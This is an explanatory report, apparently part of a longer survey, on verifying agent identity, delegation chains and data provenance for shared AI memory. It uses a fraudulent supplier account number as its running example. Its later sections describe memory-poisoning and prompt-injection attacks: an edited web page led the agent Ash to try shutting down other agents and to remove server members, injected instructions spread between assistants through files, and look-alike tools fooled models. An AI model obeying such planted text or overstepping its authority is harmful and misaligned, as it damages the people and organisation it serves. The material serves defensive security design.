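There is no agreed way yet to identify an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, asked industry, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. Zou and colleagues propose binding together who built the agent, what code it runs and who authorised its deployment.

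For a shared memory, it makes sense to give each running instance of a program its own credential, which also names the program, and to record the person the instance is working for alongside that credential. The company can then search for errors by program, instance or person.

### A credential for each running agent

Companies already need to identify the programs on their servers, and many use an open standard called SPIFFE that is older than AI agents. It calls a running program a workload. In the usual arrangement, a research agent gets its identity as follows:

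1. An administrator registers the research agent by giving it a name and describing how to recognise it, for example by its software package and the system account it runs under.
2. A new copy of the agent starts and asks an identity service on the same machine for a credential. It doesn't need a password.
3. The identity service asks the operating system which program made the request and compares the answer with the registration.
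4. If they match, the service issues a certificate containing the agent's name, along with a private key. The certificate typically expires within hours, and the service replaces it automatically.
5. The agent uses the certificate to open a mutually authenticated connection to the memory service, which reads the agent's name from it.

Settings files contain no long-lived password for an attacker to copy. The software around the model holds the private key, so text in the model's input can't make the model reveal it.

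Copies of a program often share one SPIFFE name. The company can tell them apart by adding an instance number to the name or by having the memory service save each certificate's serial number.

Designs for AI agents differ in how finely they divide identities. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a separate system account for every agent and every class of tool server, with short-lived tokens that work for only one recipient. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) gives each agent instance a certificate for one session, plus a separate short-lived token for each class of action. *AIP* (2026) notes that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production but argues that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly. The delay would hardly matter for the purchasing assistant, whose agents work for minutes at a time, but it could matter for a system that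 starts hundreds of helper agents for a few seconds each.

A SPIFFE certificate proves that the research agent is connected, but it doesn't say that the agent is working for Bob.

### From Bob to the payments agent

If Bob gave the agent his own login token, the memory service would identify the agent as Bob and log its actions as his. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this impersonation and says that both it and broad keys that never change destroy accountability.

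OAuth, the standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing their password, has an extension called token exchange that keeps both names. Suppose Bob asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and pay it:

1. Bob logs in, and the login service issues a token that names him and is valid only at the research agent.
2. The research agent wants to save a note. It sends the login service Bob's token and proof of its own identity.
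3. The login service checks both and issues a new token for the memory service. The "sub" field (for subject) contains Bob's identifier, and the "act" field (for actor) contains the research agent's. The token may allow the agent to add notes but not to change payment details.
4. The memory service verifies the token and copies both identifiers into the record.
5. The research agent finds the invoice and hands the job to the payments agent, with a token made out for that agent.
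6. The payments agent exchanges that token, with proof of its own identity, for one that the payment system will accept.

The last token contains the whole delegation chain, the list of parties through which the job passed:

sub: Bob; act: payments agent (act: research agent)

Each token exchange adds one level inside the "act" field. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that the most common configuration error is in how the login service checks the incoming token during an exchange. The service should check that the token was meant for the agent presenting it, but operators set it to check for the final destination instead, so it rejects valid tokens.

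The payment system should allow an action only if Bob's permissions, the payments agent's permissions and the token all allow it. If Bob may order goods but not change account details, an agent working for him may not change them either, even if the same agent could do so for Alice. This prevents the confused deputy problem, provided that the system receiving the token looks up Bob's rights. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a setting that checks the human's permissions and logs the identities of both the human and the agent in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers.

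Under the token exchange standard, recipients decide on access based on the subject and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. This is reasonable for a payment, but the earlier agents may matter more for a memory record, since the false account number came in through the research agent. The memory service should therefore store the full chain.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. For example, if an outside translation agent without credentials worked between the company's two agents, the payments agent could not tell whether Bob's request had arrived unchanged.

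A single token can also cover messages from more than one person. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that SPIFFE and token exchange attach an identity to a workload, session or token, not to each action. Suppose Alice joins Bob's conversation while the research agent still holds a valid token for Bob. Unless the application requests a new token when the speaker changes, the agent will save her words under his name. *aiAuthZ* proposes authenticating each action separately and linking it to the person who most recently authorised the session.

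### One account for all agents

The simplest arrangement is for both agents to share one service account (a login meant for programs) with a single permanent key. The table compares what the memory service can determine about the research agent's note from four kinds of credential.

| Credential | What the log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One service account for all agents | The purchasing assistant | The agent and the person |
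| Bob's own token | Bob | The agent |
| The research agent's certificate | The research agent | The person |
| Exchanged token | The research agent, working for Bob | The sender of the email |

With a shared account, the company can't give its agents different rights. The account needs permission to make payments because the payments agent uses it, so the research agent, which reads email from strangers, gets that permission too. If someone steals the key, the company has to replace it for every agent at once. The memory also can't let Alice's requests change payment details while refusing Bob's, because both arrive from the same account.

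Records written under a shared account are hard to repair. If the company learns that malicious emails misled the research agent in March, it can't separate that agent's notes from the rest, so it has to check or discard everything the assistant wrote that month.

### What the standards cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to include an access token in every web request to a protected server. The server must check that the token was issued for it and may not accept or pass on any other token. An agent therefore may not send Bob's general login token to a memory server, and the server may not forward it.

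Authorization is optional in MCP, and its authorization rules apply only to connections over the web. A server that runs as a local program on the user's machine takes its credentials from that machine's settings, so the operator of a local memory store may have no verified user to record beyond the machine's own account.

The July 2026 revision tightened several of these checks. Tabata explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that a client must now check which login server sent a response, if the response identifies it, and may not reuse one login server's credentials with another. Tabata notes that these ideas had long been used elsewhere. The revision also clarifies how an agent can request extra permissions during a task. A token with more permissions doesn't show that Alice is present unless the login service also requires her to prove her identity again.

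MCP can also identify the agent program. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a program can now identify itself by a web address that it controls, and an extension lets agents hold their own credentials. All running copies of a program can share the same web address. Another extension, which the MCP project declared stable in 2026, lets companies manage employees' access to MCP servers through their central login service.

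The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists its address, its abilities and the kind of login it requires. *Card Signing*, from the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that an attacker who can replace the card can redirect requests to another server or remove the login requirement. Version 1.0 of A2A therefore lets publishers sign their cards, and clients should check any signature they find. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately.

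*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a valid signature isn't enough, because the company also has to decide which signers to trust and what to do when one withdraws a key. A signed card shows who published an agent's description, but it doesn't prove that a particular message came from that agent or verify the message's contents.

Other work is at an earlier stage. *AIP* reviewed four drafts submitted in early 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards:

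- AIMS combines existing identity standards into one model, but its authorization section was still an empty placeholder.
- A draft from the WIMSE group ties an agent's identity to its owner's. It works between two parties but not along a chain of several agents.
- Agentic JWT adds information about agents to signed tokens. An agent that wants to pass on fewer rights has to obtain a new token, which breaks the cryptographic chain.
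- SCIM for agents covers creating and removing agents' accounts, not what they do while running.

*AIP* proposes a rival protocol, so stressing these gaps helps its case, and the drafts may have changed since. As of November 2026, using SPIFFE to authenticate programs to OAuth login servers was still an IETF draft, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

NIST's paper is also a draft, and so far it contains more questions than requirements. It received over 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a wider NIST initiative on agent standards, announced the same month, which includes research on agent identity. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a paper on agent identity in 2025. It supports "on-behalf-of" tokens, which *AI Identity*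 describes as naming the user and the agent separately, like the tokens in Bob's example. *AI Identity* also reports that NIST's project and industry guidelines describe the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to wider use.

| Standard or guidance | Status in late 2026 | What it can verify | Rules for memory writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization | Published, optional | The token behind a web request | None |
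| Signed A2A cards | Published, optional | Who published an agent's description | None |
| SPIFFE | Established | Which program is running | None |
| IETF drafts on agents | Drafts | Agents, their owners or their accounts | None in *AIP*'s account |
| NIST concept paper | Draft | Nothing yet | No requirements yet |
| On-behalf-of tokens | In use, no standard chain format | The user and the agent behind a request | None |
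| AWS guidance | Published by one vendor | Whether a stored record has changed | Yes |

Only the last entry, AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, deals with memory directly. It recommends keeping a separate compartment for each user or agent and each session, and validating content on every route into memory, including tool output, messages between agents and consolidation. It warns that many systems check only what arrives through the public interface. At the fourth of its five maturity levels, the system verifies a cryptographic code on every read. The code shows whether a record has changed since the memory service stored it, but not who supplied the content.

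A company can still use the general standards for its memory. If the store accepts only requests with an exchanged token, it can identify which agent is writing and for whom. The company itself has to add the step of saving those identities with the record.

### When a verified agent has been misled

An agent can pass all these checks and still write something false. If the research agent accepts the email about the supplier's new account, it will save the number with a valid certificate and a genuine token from Bob. Zou and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent has permission to write a file but fills it with text from a poisoned record. An operating system that checks only permissions would allow this.

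Shapira and colleagues observed a case in which misleading text changed after an agent, Ash, had saved a link to it. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and Ash stored the link in its memory. The researcher later added invented holidays with special instructions. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to make other agents shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A log naming Ash as the author of the stored link would have been correct throughout, but the researcher controlled the linked page.

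*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far such an attack can spread. In its simulations, the assistants had private memories and could not message one another, but their users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports and handoff notes. The attacker placed instructions in one file. An assistant that read it might save the instructions to memory and later copy them into a new file for a colleague, whose assistant could then do the same. In the main version, the instructions also told each assistant to send its new files through the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack.

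The researchers ran 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each. In the table, one hop means the original file affected an assistant, and each further hop means the attack reached another assistant through a new file.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs reaching one hop | Runs reaching four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% |
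| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

They also estimated the probability p that an attack continues from one hop to the next, allowing for simulations that ended before the attack did. The chance of reaching hop h is then

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h − 1)

where S(1) is the chance of reaching the first hop. For Luna, p was 0.71, so the number of surviving attacks halves about every two hops. For DeepSeek it was 0.98, which means that the attack hardly weakens. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running Luna, and some chains were eight hops long.

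Verifying the authors would not have stopped this attack. After the first file, the files that spread it came from real colleagues' assistants, which were doing work their users had requested. Each assistant's signature would have been valid, so a rule to accept files only from verified colleagues would have let the attack through.

The attack took considerable effort to build because the researchers tuned the instructions separately for each model. This took 4,002 test jobs for Luna. They stopped after 571 jobs with Grok 4.6 because of the cost, and by then about a fifth of attacks reached a second assistant. The main version also needs assistants that can send files to an unknown server, and a company can block such transfers.

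A shared memory could help the attack spread, though the study did not test one. The main limit on the attack was that assistants often didn't come across an infected file. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the files read by unaffected assistants contained the attack, but an assistant that read one adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time. In a shared store, any agent whose request retrieves the false record will read it, even if no agent has copied it into a file and passed it on.

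Verified authorship is more useful once someone has noticed the attack. In one of the large simulations, a single file accounted for 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps. Across all the large simulations, the most prolific fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of the spread. With a reliable record of who wrote each file and what they had read before writing it, a company could trace the infections back to such a file and remove it. Clearing one assistant's memory isn't enough, because the next infected file it reads can restore the attack.

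The researchers also tested a classifier that judged whether an instruction about to enter memory seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The result is promising, but the test was small and the classifier had to infer the source from the text, which an attacker can reword. It also looks for instructions, so it could miss a statement of fact such as the supplier's new account number. Bob's token and the research agent's certificate establish how the number entered memory, but the company has to verify the email itself to learn whether the supplier sent it.

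## Verifying the origin of outside data

The supplier has no account at the purchasing company, so the company can't identify it through a login and has to rely on whatever proof of origin comes with the data. That proof may authenticate the connection that delivered the data or the data itself. Once the data is in memory, a reader can check only proof that authenticates the data itself.

### What HTTPS proves, and to whom

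Suppose the research agent reads the supplier's payment page over HTTPS, the protected connection that most websites use:

1. The server presents a certificate for the supplier's domain name.
2. It signs the opening messages of this connection with the matching private key, which proves that it holds the key.
3. The server and the fetching program agree on shared secret keys, which they use to encrypt later messages and detect changes to them.
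4. The server sends the page, protected by the shared keys.

The fetching program has now verified which domain's server answered, but it can't prove this to anyone else. The server signs only the opening messages, not the page. The shared keys protect the page, but the fetching program also holds them, so it could have made up any page and protected it in the same way. When the payments agent finds the text in memory two weeks later, it has to rely entirely on the program that stored the text to have recorded its origin correctly.

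If the supplier had signed the page, the payments agent could check the signature with the supplier's public key, no matter which programs had handled the page in between. The memory would have to keep the exact signed text, not just the research agent's summary.

For unsigned pages, the company can create a weaker proof by having a service that the agents can't control fetch the page and sign a record of its address, content and retrieval time. This stops a misled research agent from inventing a page, but readers still have to trust the service. Protocols such as TLSNotary reduce that trust by giving a second party part of the shared keys, so the fetching program can't forge a page alone.

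### Web pages and domain names

*Signed Exchanges (SXGs)*, from web.dev, describes a format for signed web pages. A site signs a request together with its response, so a browser can verify the page no matter which server delivers it. The format was meant to let search engines load results faster, not to preserve evidence. Google advises sites to let signed copies expire within seven days, or within one day if they contain JavaScript, so the signature on a record in long-term memory would usually expire while the record was still stored.

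Support is also shrinking. Cloudflare (2026), whose network delivers many websites, switched the feature off in October 2025 and ended support in June 2026. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new page format for agents, with a cryptographic record of where content came from and how closely people supervised it. For an ordinary page, the company still has only the connection as evidence of where the content came from.

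The connection identifies only a domain name, which often isn't specific enough to show who wrote the text. Suppose the supplier sells through a large online marketplace, and a stranger comments under its listing that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The comment arrives over the same authenticated connection as the marketplace's own text. If the memory records only the domain, the stranger's claim is trusted as much as that text. Code-hosting and document-sharing sites have the same problem, since one domain can serve millions of unrelated authors.

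The fetching program should save the full address and the account that posted the text. It should take the account from the site's structured data where possible, because a commenter can type text that looks like an official notice. Even then, the company knows only that the site attributes the comment to that account.

A domain name can be misleading even when a page has only one author. An attacker can register a name one letter away from the supplier's and get a valid certificate for it, so the software has to compare the domain with the one in the supplier registry. If the supplier lets its domain lapse, the next owner can also get a valid certificate for it.

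### Emails and forwarding

Most business email carries a signature on the message itself, under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):

1. The supplier's mail server computes a hash of the message body and signs it together with selected header lines, including the "From" line.
2. It adds the signature to the message, along with the signing domain and the name of the key.
3. The company's mail server looks up the public key in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains, and checks the signature.

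Because the signature is sent with the email, the company can check it again later if it keeps the original message. Domain owners replace their keys and may remove the old ones from the directory, so the company should also save the public key and the date it looked the key up.

DKIM identifies a domain rather than a person, so the supplier's server signs mail from its finance director and from an intern in the same way. If a small supplier uses a free mail service, the signature may identify only that service. The signing domain also doesn't have to match the "From" line, so a thief can put the supplier's address there and sign with a different domain. A companion standard, DMARC, checks that the "From" domain matches one verified by DKIM or by a check of the sending server.

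What happens to the signature in forwarding depends on the method:

- Automatic forwarding that leaves the signed parts unchanged preserves the signature.
- A mailing list that adds a footer or changes the subject line usually breaks it. A failed check is therefore not proof of forgery.
- When Bob presses "Forward", his mail program creates a new message with the old text inside. The company's own server signs it, and nothing shows whether Bob changed the account number. If he attaches the original email instead, its signature survives.

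Another standard, ARC, lets a forwarding server sign a statement listing the checks the message passed when it reached that server. The recipient then has to trust the server.

None of these checks helps if a thief has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. The supplier's server signs the thief's email, and the thief can reply in an existing conversation about a real invoice. The company needs a separate way to reach the supplier, such as a phone number it had on file before the email arrived.

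### Files and images

Photos, videos and documents can carry Content Credentials, a signed record of where a file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes the specification. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the credentials are optional for creators, and most upload routes remove them, as do screenshots and re-encoding. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a missing credential leaves a file's origin unresolved, so an agent shouldn't treat an unsigned photo as fake.

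As with any signature, a valid credential doesn't show that the signed record is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated image with a validly signed claim of human authorship.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that C2PA isn't ready for uses such as financial disclosure or legal evidence. They found several faults that matter for a long-term memory:

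- Checking software doesn't have to look for withdrawn certificates. Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checker still called the signature valid and another called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
- An attacker can replace the timestamp without detection.
- The signature can leave out parts of a file. The researchers changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checker displayed the false location without a warning.
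- Credentials expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

Google's phone and a January 2026 version of the specification incorporate some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of the remaining concerns. Because of the expiry problem, a memory service should check a credential when the file arrives and store the result with the date. A later reader can then see that the file once passed, but has to trust the service's record.

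Few files have credentials to check. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by a standards body for the news industry, found them on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 publishers in November 2026. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the survey samples only the main photo of each article, which is more likely than other images to keep its embedded data. The share across all news images is probably lower.

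IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images had credentials in July. Thirteen of the credentials were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. The certificates came from OpenAI (6), IPTC itself (4), Adobe (3) and Canva (2), so none identified a newspaper as the signer.

Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports a higher figure, with credentials on 5.8% of 31,734 images submitted to a Japanese AI-image checker. People who use such a tool probably submit more AI-generated images than they see in the news, and some image generators add credentials automatically.

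Some publishers sign their content routinely. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC describes it as the first news provider to do so. But software may not read credentials even when they remain attached to a file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 test in which Pinterest recognised the C2PA data in OpenAI's images but not in Google's.

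### Tools and databases

Neither HTTPS nor a mutually authenticated connection leaves proof of the data's origin for a later reader. A signed response does, if the signature also covers the question. If the bank confirmation service signed only the word "yes", an attacker could attach that answer to a different account number. The service should sign the supplier's name, the account number, the answer and the time together.

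According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. These signatures let each company's service detect changes when a developer sends the material back. Outsiders can't use them to verify where the material came from, and a signature on a tool call covers the model's request, not the tool's answer. Logs rarely make up for these limits. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of agent logs that reveal tampering.

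An agent may also call the wrong tool. MCP requires a tool's name to be unique on its own server but not across servers. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected agents to a legitimate server with a tool for fetching datasets and to an attacker's server with a look-alike tool. They varied the look-alike's name, description and input format, and ran each combination 50 times per model. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

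When the false tool copied all three features, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked the user for clarification in the rest. When the false tool had the same name and description but an unsuitable input format, no model chose it.

The perfect scores may exaggerate the models' preference for the attacker. With identical descriptions, a model has little basis for choosing, so an incidental detail such as tool order might have decided it. A further test avoided this problem by using unrelated names and descriptions that claimed official approval. Across five names, DeepSeek still chose the false tool in 70% of runs, Gemini in 46%, GPT-5.4 in 25% and Qwen in 20%. Claude never did, though it asked for clarification in 22%.

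At the purchasing company, an attacker's server could offer its own "bank confirmation" tool. The connection would be authenticated, but it would be a connection to the attacker's server. The company should therefore fix in its software which server provides bank confirmations, and the memory should record the server's verified identity instead of the tool's name. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an MCP extension that would authenticate messages and attest to a server's capabilities.

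### Code repositories

Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, identifies each saved version by a hash that covers the files, the author line and the previous version's hash. If the research agent stores this hash with a note about the code, a later reader can fetch the same version. The author line doesn't prove who wrote the code, because anyone who saves a version can enter any name.

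Developers can also sign the versions they save. A valid signature shows which key signed the code, but the reader still has to find out whose key it is. GitHub uses its own key to sign changes made through its website, so the signature shows that GitHub processed the change, and the reader has to trust GitHub to have identified the developer. None of these signatures cover the comments and bug reports on a project's pages, which strangers may be able to write.

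Signing wouldn't have stopped MemoryTrap, the attack in which a project's installation script rewrote an agent's memory. The developer had chosen to install an untrusted project, and the project's author could have signed the malicious script correctly.

### The supplier's account number by four routes

Suppose the new account number turns up in all four places where the company might look:

| Where the number appears | What the company can verify | What remains unknown |
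|---|---|---|
| Email with a valid DKIM signature | The supplier's domain signed this message | Whether a thief is using the mailbox |
| Supplier's website | A server for the supplier's domain sent the page | Whether the page is current and nobody has broken into the site |
| Internal registry | The registry returned this number | Where the clerk who entered it got it |
| Bank confirmation service | The service matched the account to the named company | Whether the supplier wants this invoice paid there |

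The email and the website give the same information, but they aren't independent. Anyone who controls the supplier's domain can publish a new DKIM key and get a certificate for the website, so an attacker who breaks in once can fake both. Louck's rule requires two independent trusted vouchers, and neither the email nor the website counts as one.

The registry and the bank service can count as the two vouchers, as long as the registry's number doesn't come from the same email. To ensure this, the clerk can call the supplier at the phone number already on file before updating the registry.

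The assistant also has to be careful about what it asks the bank. Louck treats a tool's answer as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every input to the call is trusted. If the assistant asks whether the account number from the email belongs to the supplier, that number is an untrusted input, so the bank's answer would also be untrusted if the rule were applied strictly.

The assistant could instead send only the supplier's details from the registry and have software compare the account the bank returns with the one in the email. If the service answers only yes or no, the company needs an exception for that answer, which is reasonable because the bank checks the number against its own records rather than just repeating it. The supplier's name must still come from the registry, since otherwise a thief could name a company they own and get a truthful "yes".

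### Genuine sources with false content

An authentic page can be wrong without any attack. If the supplier closes a bank account and forgets to update its website, the page still passes every check, even though the account number on it is useless. A signature would make the error traceable to the supplier, but detecting it would require another source, such as the bank.

A trusted tool can also return text written by an attacker. For example, if suppliers can fill in a notes field in the registry through a web form, a thief with a supplier's password can enter a new account number there. The registry then returns the note in a correctly signed response. Louck's check on inputs doesn't catch this, because the assistant sent the registry nothing untrusted and the false text was already in the registry's database.

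The approved list therefore has to name fields as well as tools. The company could trust the registry's account field, which only finance staff can edit, and treat the notes field as outside text. It would also need to treat the pages a search tool returns as outside text, because strangers wrote them.

### Keeping what nobody can verify

Much of what the research agent reads will have no signature that a later reader can check. The company doesn't have to discard this material. It can store the text with three facts that the fetching program records:

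- The full address, so that someone can find the source again.
- The time of the fetch, because the page or the domain's owner may change.
- A hash of the content, which reveals changes to the stored copy and differences from the current page. Advertisements and dates can alter a page on every visit, so the program should also hash the extracted text.

If Ash had stored a hash along with its link to the "constitution", software could have detected the researcher's edits before Ash followed the new instructions.

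The memory service can then let such records inform answers but not trigger consequential actions. Louck tested this restriction with agents that looked up a value over several steps and then made a payment or sent data. Without a defence, agents fetched a poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 runs, but they never did so with the restriction. It also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four published memory attacks, while agents without it carried out the attacker's action in 38.2% of attempts. The agents completed the same number of harmless tasks with or without the restriction.

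The restriction doesn't protect people who read the answers. In Louck's tests, false records still biased answers under every defence. If the assistant tells Bob that the supplier has a new account, he may type the number into the bank's website himself. The assistant should therefore give the source and its status in the same sentence, for example, "An email received on 3 March gives a new account number, which nobody has confirmed."

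## Attaching a verified identity to each record and enforcing it

The assistant can tell Bob that an account number came from an unconfirmed email only if the record still contains that fact when it is retrieved. Login tokens, agents' certificates and email signatures establish where a record came from when it is written. To make those results useful two weeks later, the memory service has to store them with the text, keep them in every summary, and check them before an agent acts.

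### The fields of a record

Memory records have no standard format yet. A draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026 proposes common meanings for a record's scope, identity, version, provenance and history, but does not specify how to implement them. Published designs share enough features to suggest the format below, which is filled in for the research agent's note about the supplier's new account.

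| Field | Value for the account note | What fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "An email gives a new account for this supplier", and the number | The model |
| Content hash | Fingerprint of exactly that text | Memory service |
| Author | Unknown person using the supplier's domain | Mail software |
| Agent | Research agent, with its instance number | Memory service, from the agent's token |
| Person acted for | Bob's identifier | Memory service, from the same token |
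| Source | The email's message number and a hash of the original | Program that fetched the email |
| How each was verified | Bob by login, the agent by certificate, the domain by DKIM | Programs that made the checks |
| Scope | Purchasing and finance staff may read it; it may not trigger payments | Policy software |
| Parent records | The stored email | Application that assembled the model's input |
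| Time | 3 March, 10:14 | Memory service |
| Signature | Covers every field above | Signing service |

The verification field lets a rule distinguish strong evidence from weak. A change to Alice's payment details might require that she proved her identity on her phone a minute ago, while a change to her preferred report format might require only this morning's login. Records from unverified sources have the field too, with the value "not verified".

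Ouyang and Hou (2026) sign a similar record in *MemLineage*. The signature covers every other field, so an attacker who can edit the store can't keep the text but replace Bob's identifier with Alice's. They also specify exactly how software converts the fields to bytes, because an ambiguous encoding could let two different records share one signature. Each record contains a hash of the model's entire input at the time of writing, so an investigator can later confirm what the model had read if the company keeps those inputs.

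### Why the model fills only one field

A malicious email can influence anything the model writes, so the model should supply only the content. Xu and colleagues enforce this by having software take the source from the channel, the user's confirmation from an event in the interface, and the level of risk from the tool's definition. The words "user-confirmed" in a summary have no effect if the software has no record of a confirmation. The system treats missing fields as unknown and applies the strictest rule. When the researchers deleted provenance from 20% of records, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through.

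The parent field is the hardest to fill correctly. A model can list the records it used, but it may miss one or follow an instruction to leave one out. Software can instead list everything that was in the model's input. Ouyang and Hou's software stores the latest batch of retrieved records and attaches it to whatever the agent writes next. If the agent writes without retrieving anything first, the record has no parents and the software treats it as trusted. In their tests, an attack exploiting this gap succeeded. The purchasing company's application would need to log emails and tool outputs as parents, as well as retrieved records.

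### Combining origins in a summary

Suppose Alice has written that the company pays this supplier within 30 days, and a web page gives an account number. A model merges the two into one summary. The summary now has two origins, and a reader can't assume that any given part of it came from Alice. If record m has the parents p₁ to pₙ, then

origins(m) = origins(p₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(pₙ)

authority(m) ≤ min(authority(p₁), …, authority(pₙ))

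The first line keeps a record of every source. The second prevents laundering, because repeatedly summarising a number from the web page cannot give it Alice's authority.

The second line comes from a model of data integrity that Kenneth Biba published at the MITRE Corporation in 1977. In its strict form, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data that is more trustworthy. A milder form lets the program read anything but lowers its trust level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. A summarising model fits the milder form, since anything it writes after reading a web page might reflect that page. Louck extends the principle across sessions, so a record keeps its lowered level. Louck allows the level to rise only with the support of at least two independent trusted parties or a fresh approval from the user. Xu and colleagues require a recorded approval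 that matches the person, target, type of risk and scope.

Taking a minimum works when authority has a single ranking, such as user above web page. The rights of verified people often have no such ranking. Alice may change payment details and Bob may place orders, and neither right includes the other. The company could instead give each record p a set A(p) of the actions it may support:

A(m) = A(p₁) ∩ … ∩ A(pₙ)

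A summary of one note by Alice and one by Bob could then support only actions that both of them may authorise. Likewise, only people allowed to read both notes should be able to read the summary. Otherwise, it could expose a private remark by Alice to the whole company.

### Keeping values separate

The minimum rule is safe but too restrictive, because one sentence from a web page is enough to strip Alice's authority from her own payment terms. The effect is worse if the system combines labels across a whole session. Zou and colleagues point out that such a session soon counts as both untrusted and secret, which makes most of its memory unusable. Their design instead labels each memory item separately.

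Software can go further and label each value. The supplier's record would then have one field for the payment terms, with Alice's note as its parent, and another for the account number, with the web page as its parent. Xu and colleagues define the rule for a claim q, which links part of a record to one argument of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment:

authority(q, m) ≤ min {authority(o) : o ∈ support(q)}

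Here support(q) contains only the sources behind that claim, so the web page limits what the agent may do with the account number but no longer affects the 30 days.

Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers, emails, file access and web requests, in which the model's input mixed trusted evidence with untrusted text. A rule that refused to act whenever anything untrusted was present blocked all 13. A rule that checked each argument separately let nine go through and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The cases were scripted, so they show how the rules differ but not how often a company would benefit.

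Separate labels work for values that software can copy unchanged, such as an account number. If a model reads five sources and concludes that a supplier is reliable, the conclusion depends on all five, so only the minimum rule is safe.

### What existing designs do with a stored origin

The Collaborative Memory system of Rezazadeh and colleagues uses each record's origin to control who can read it. According to *AIM*, a graph links each user to the agents that user may work with. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware and software protection for agents, says the system handles full sharing, unequal access, and permissions that change over time. But Jiang and colleagues note that it offers no formal guarantee against malicious records. If Bob is allowed to read the false account number, the system has no basis for withholding it from him.

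*Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) deals with moving memory between agents from different vendors. Hashes identify the entries and link them together, so the receiving system can detect changes. Permits limit which entries an agent can reach. If the purchasing company replaced its assistant, the new one could check that the old records had arrived intact. Jiang and colleagues point out that a verified transfer doesn't protect the receiving agent from acting on a false record.

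Ouyang and Hou use origins to control actions. Each link from a parent p to a new record c has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. Their trust scale runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new record takes the worst score among its influential parents:

trust(c) = max {trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ}

A parent record affects the trust of a new record only if the link between them exceeds the threshold τ. If every link in a chain exceeds τ, an untrusted starting point makes every later record in the chain untrusted, no matter how many summaries lie between. The system then refuses sensitive actions based on these records but still lets the agent use them to answer questions.

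They compared parent tracing with signatures alone in three scripted attacks. Parent tracing stopped all three. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which the attacker wrote records without a registered key, but not the two in which the agent itself signed the harmful record. In a live test, a model summarised a supplier's document in one session and used only the summary in the next. GPT-5.3 Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with parent tracing.

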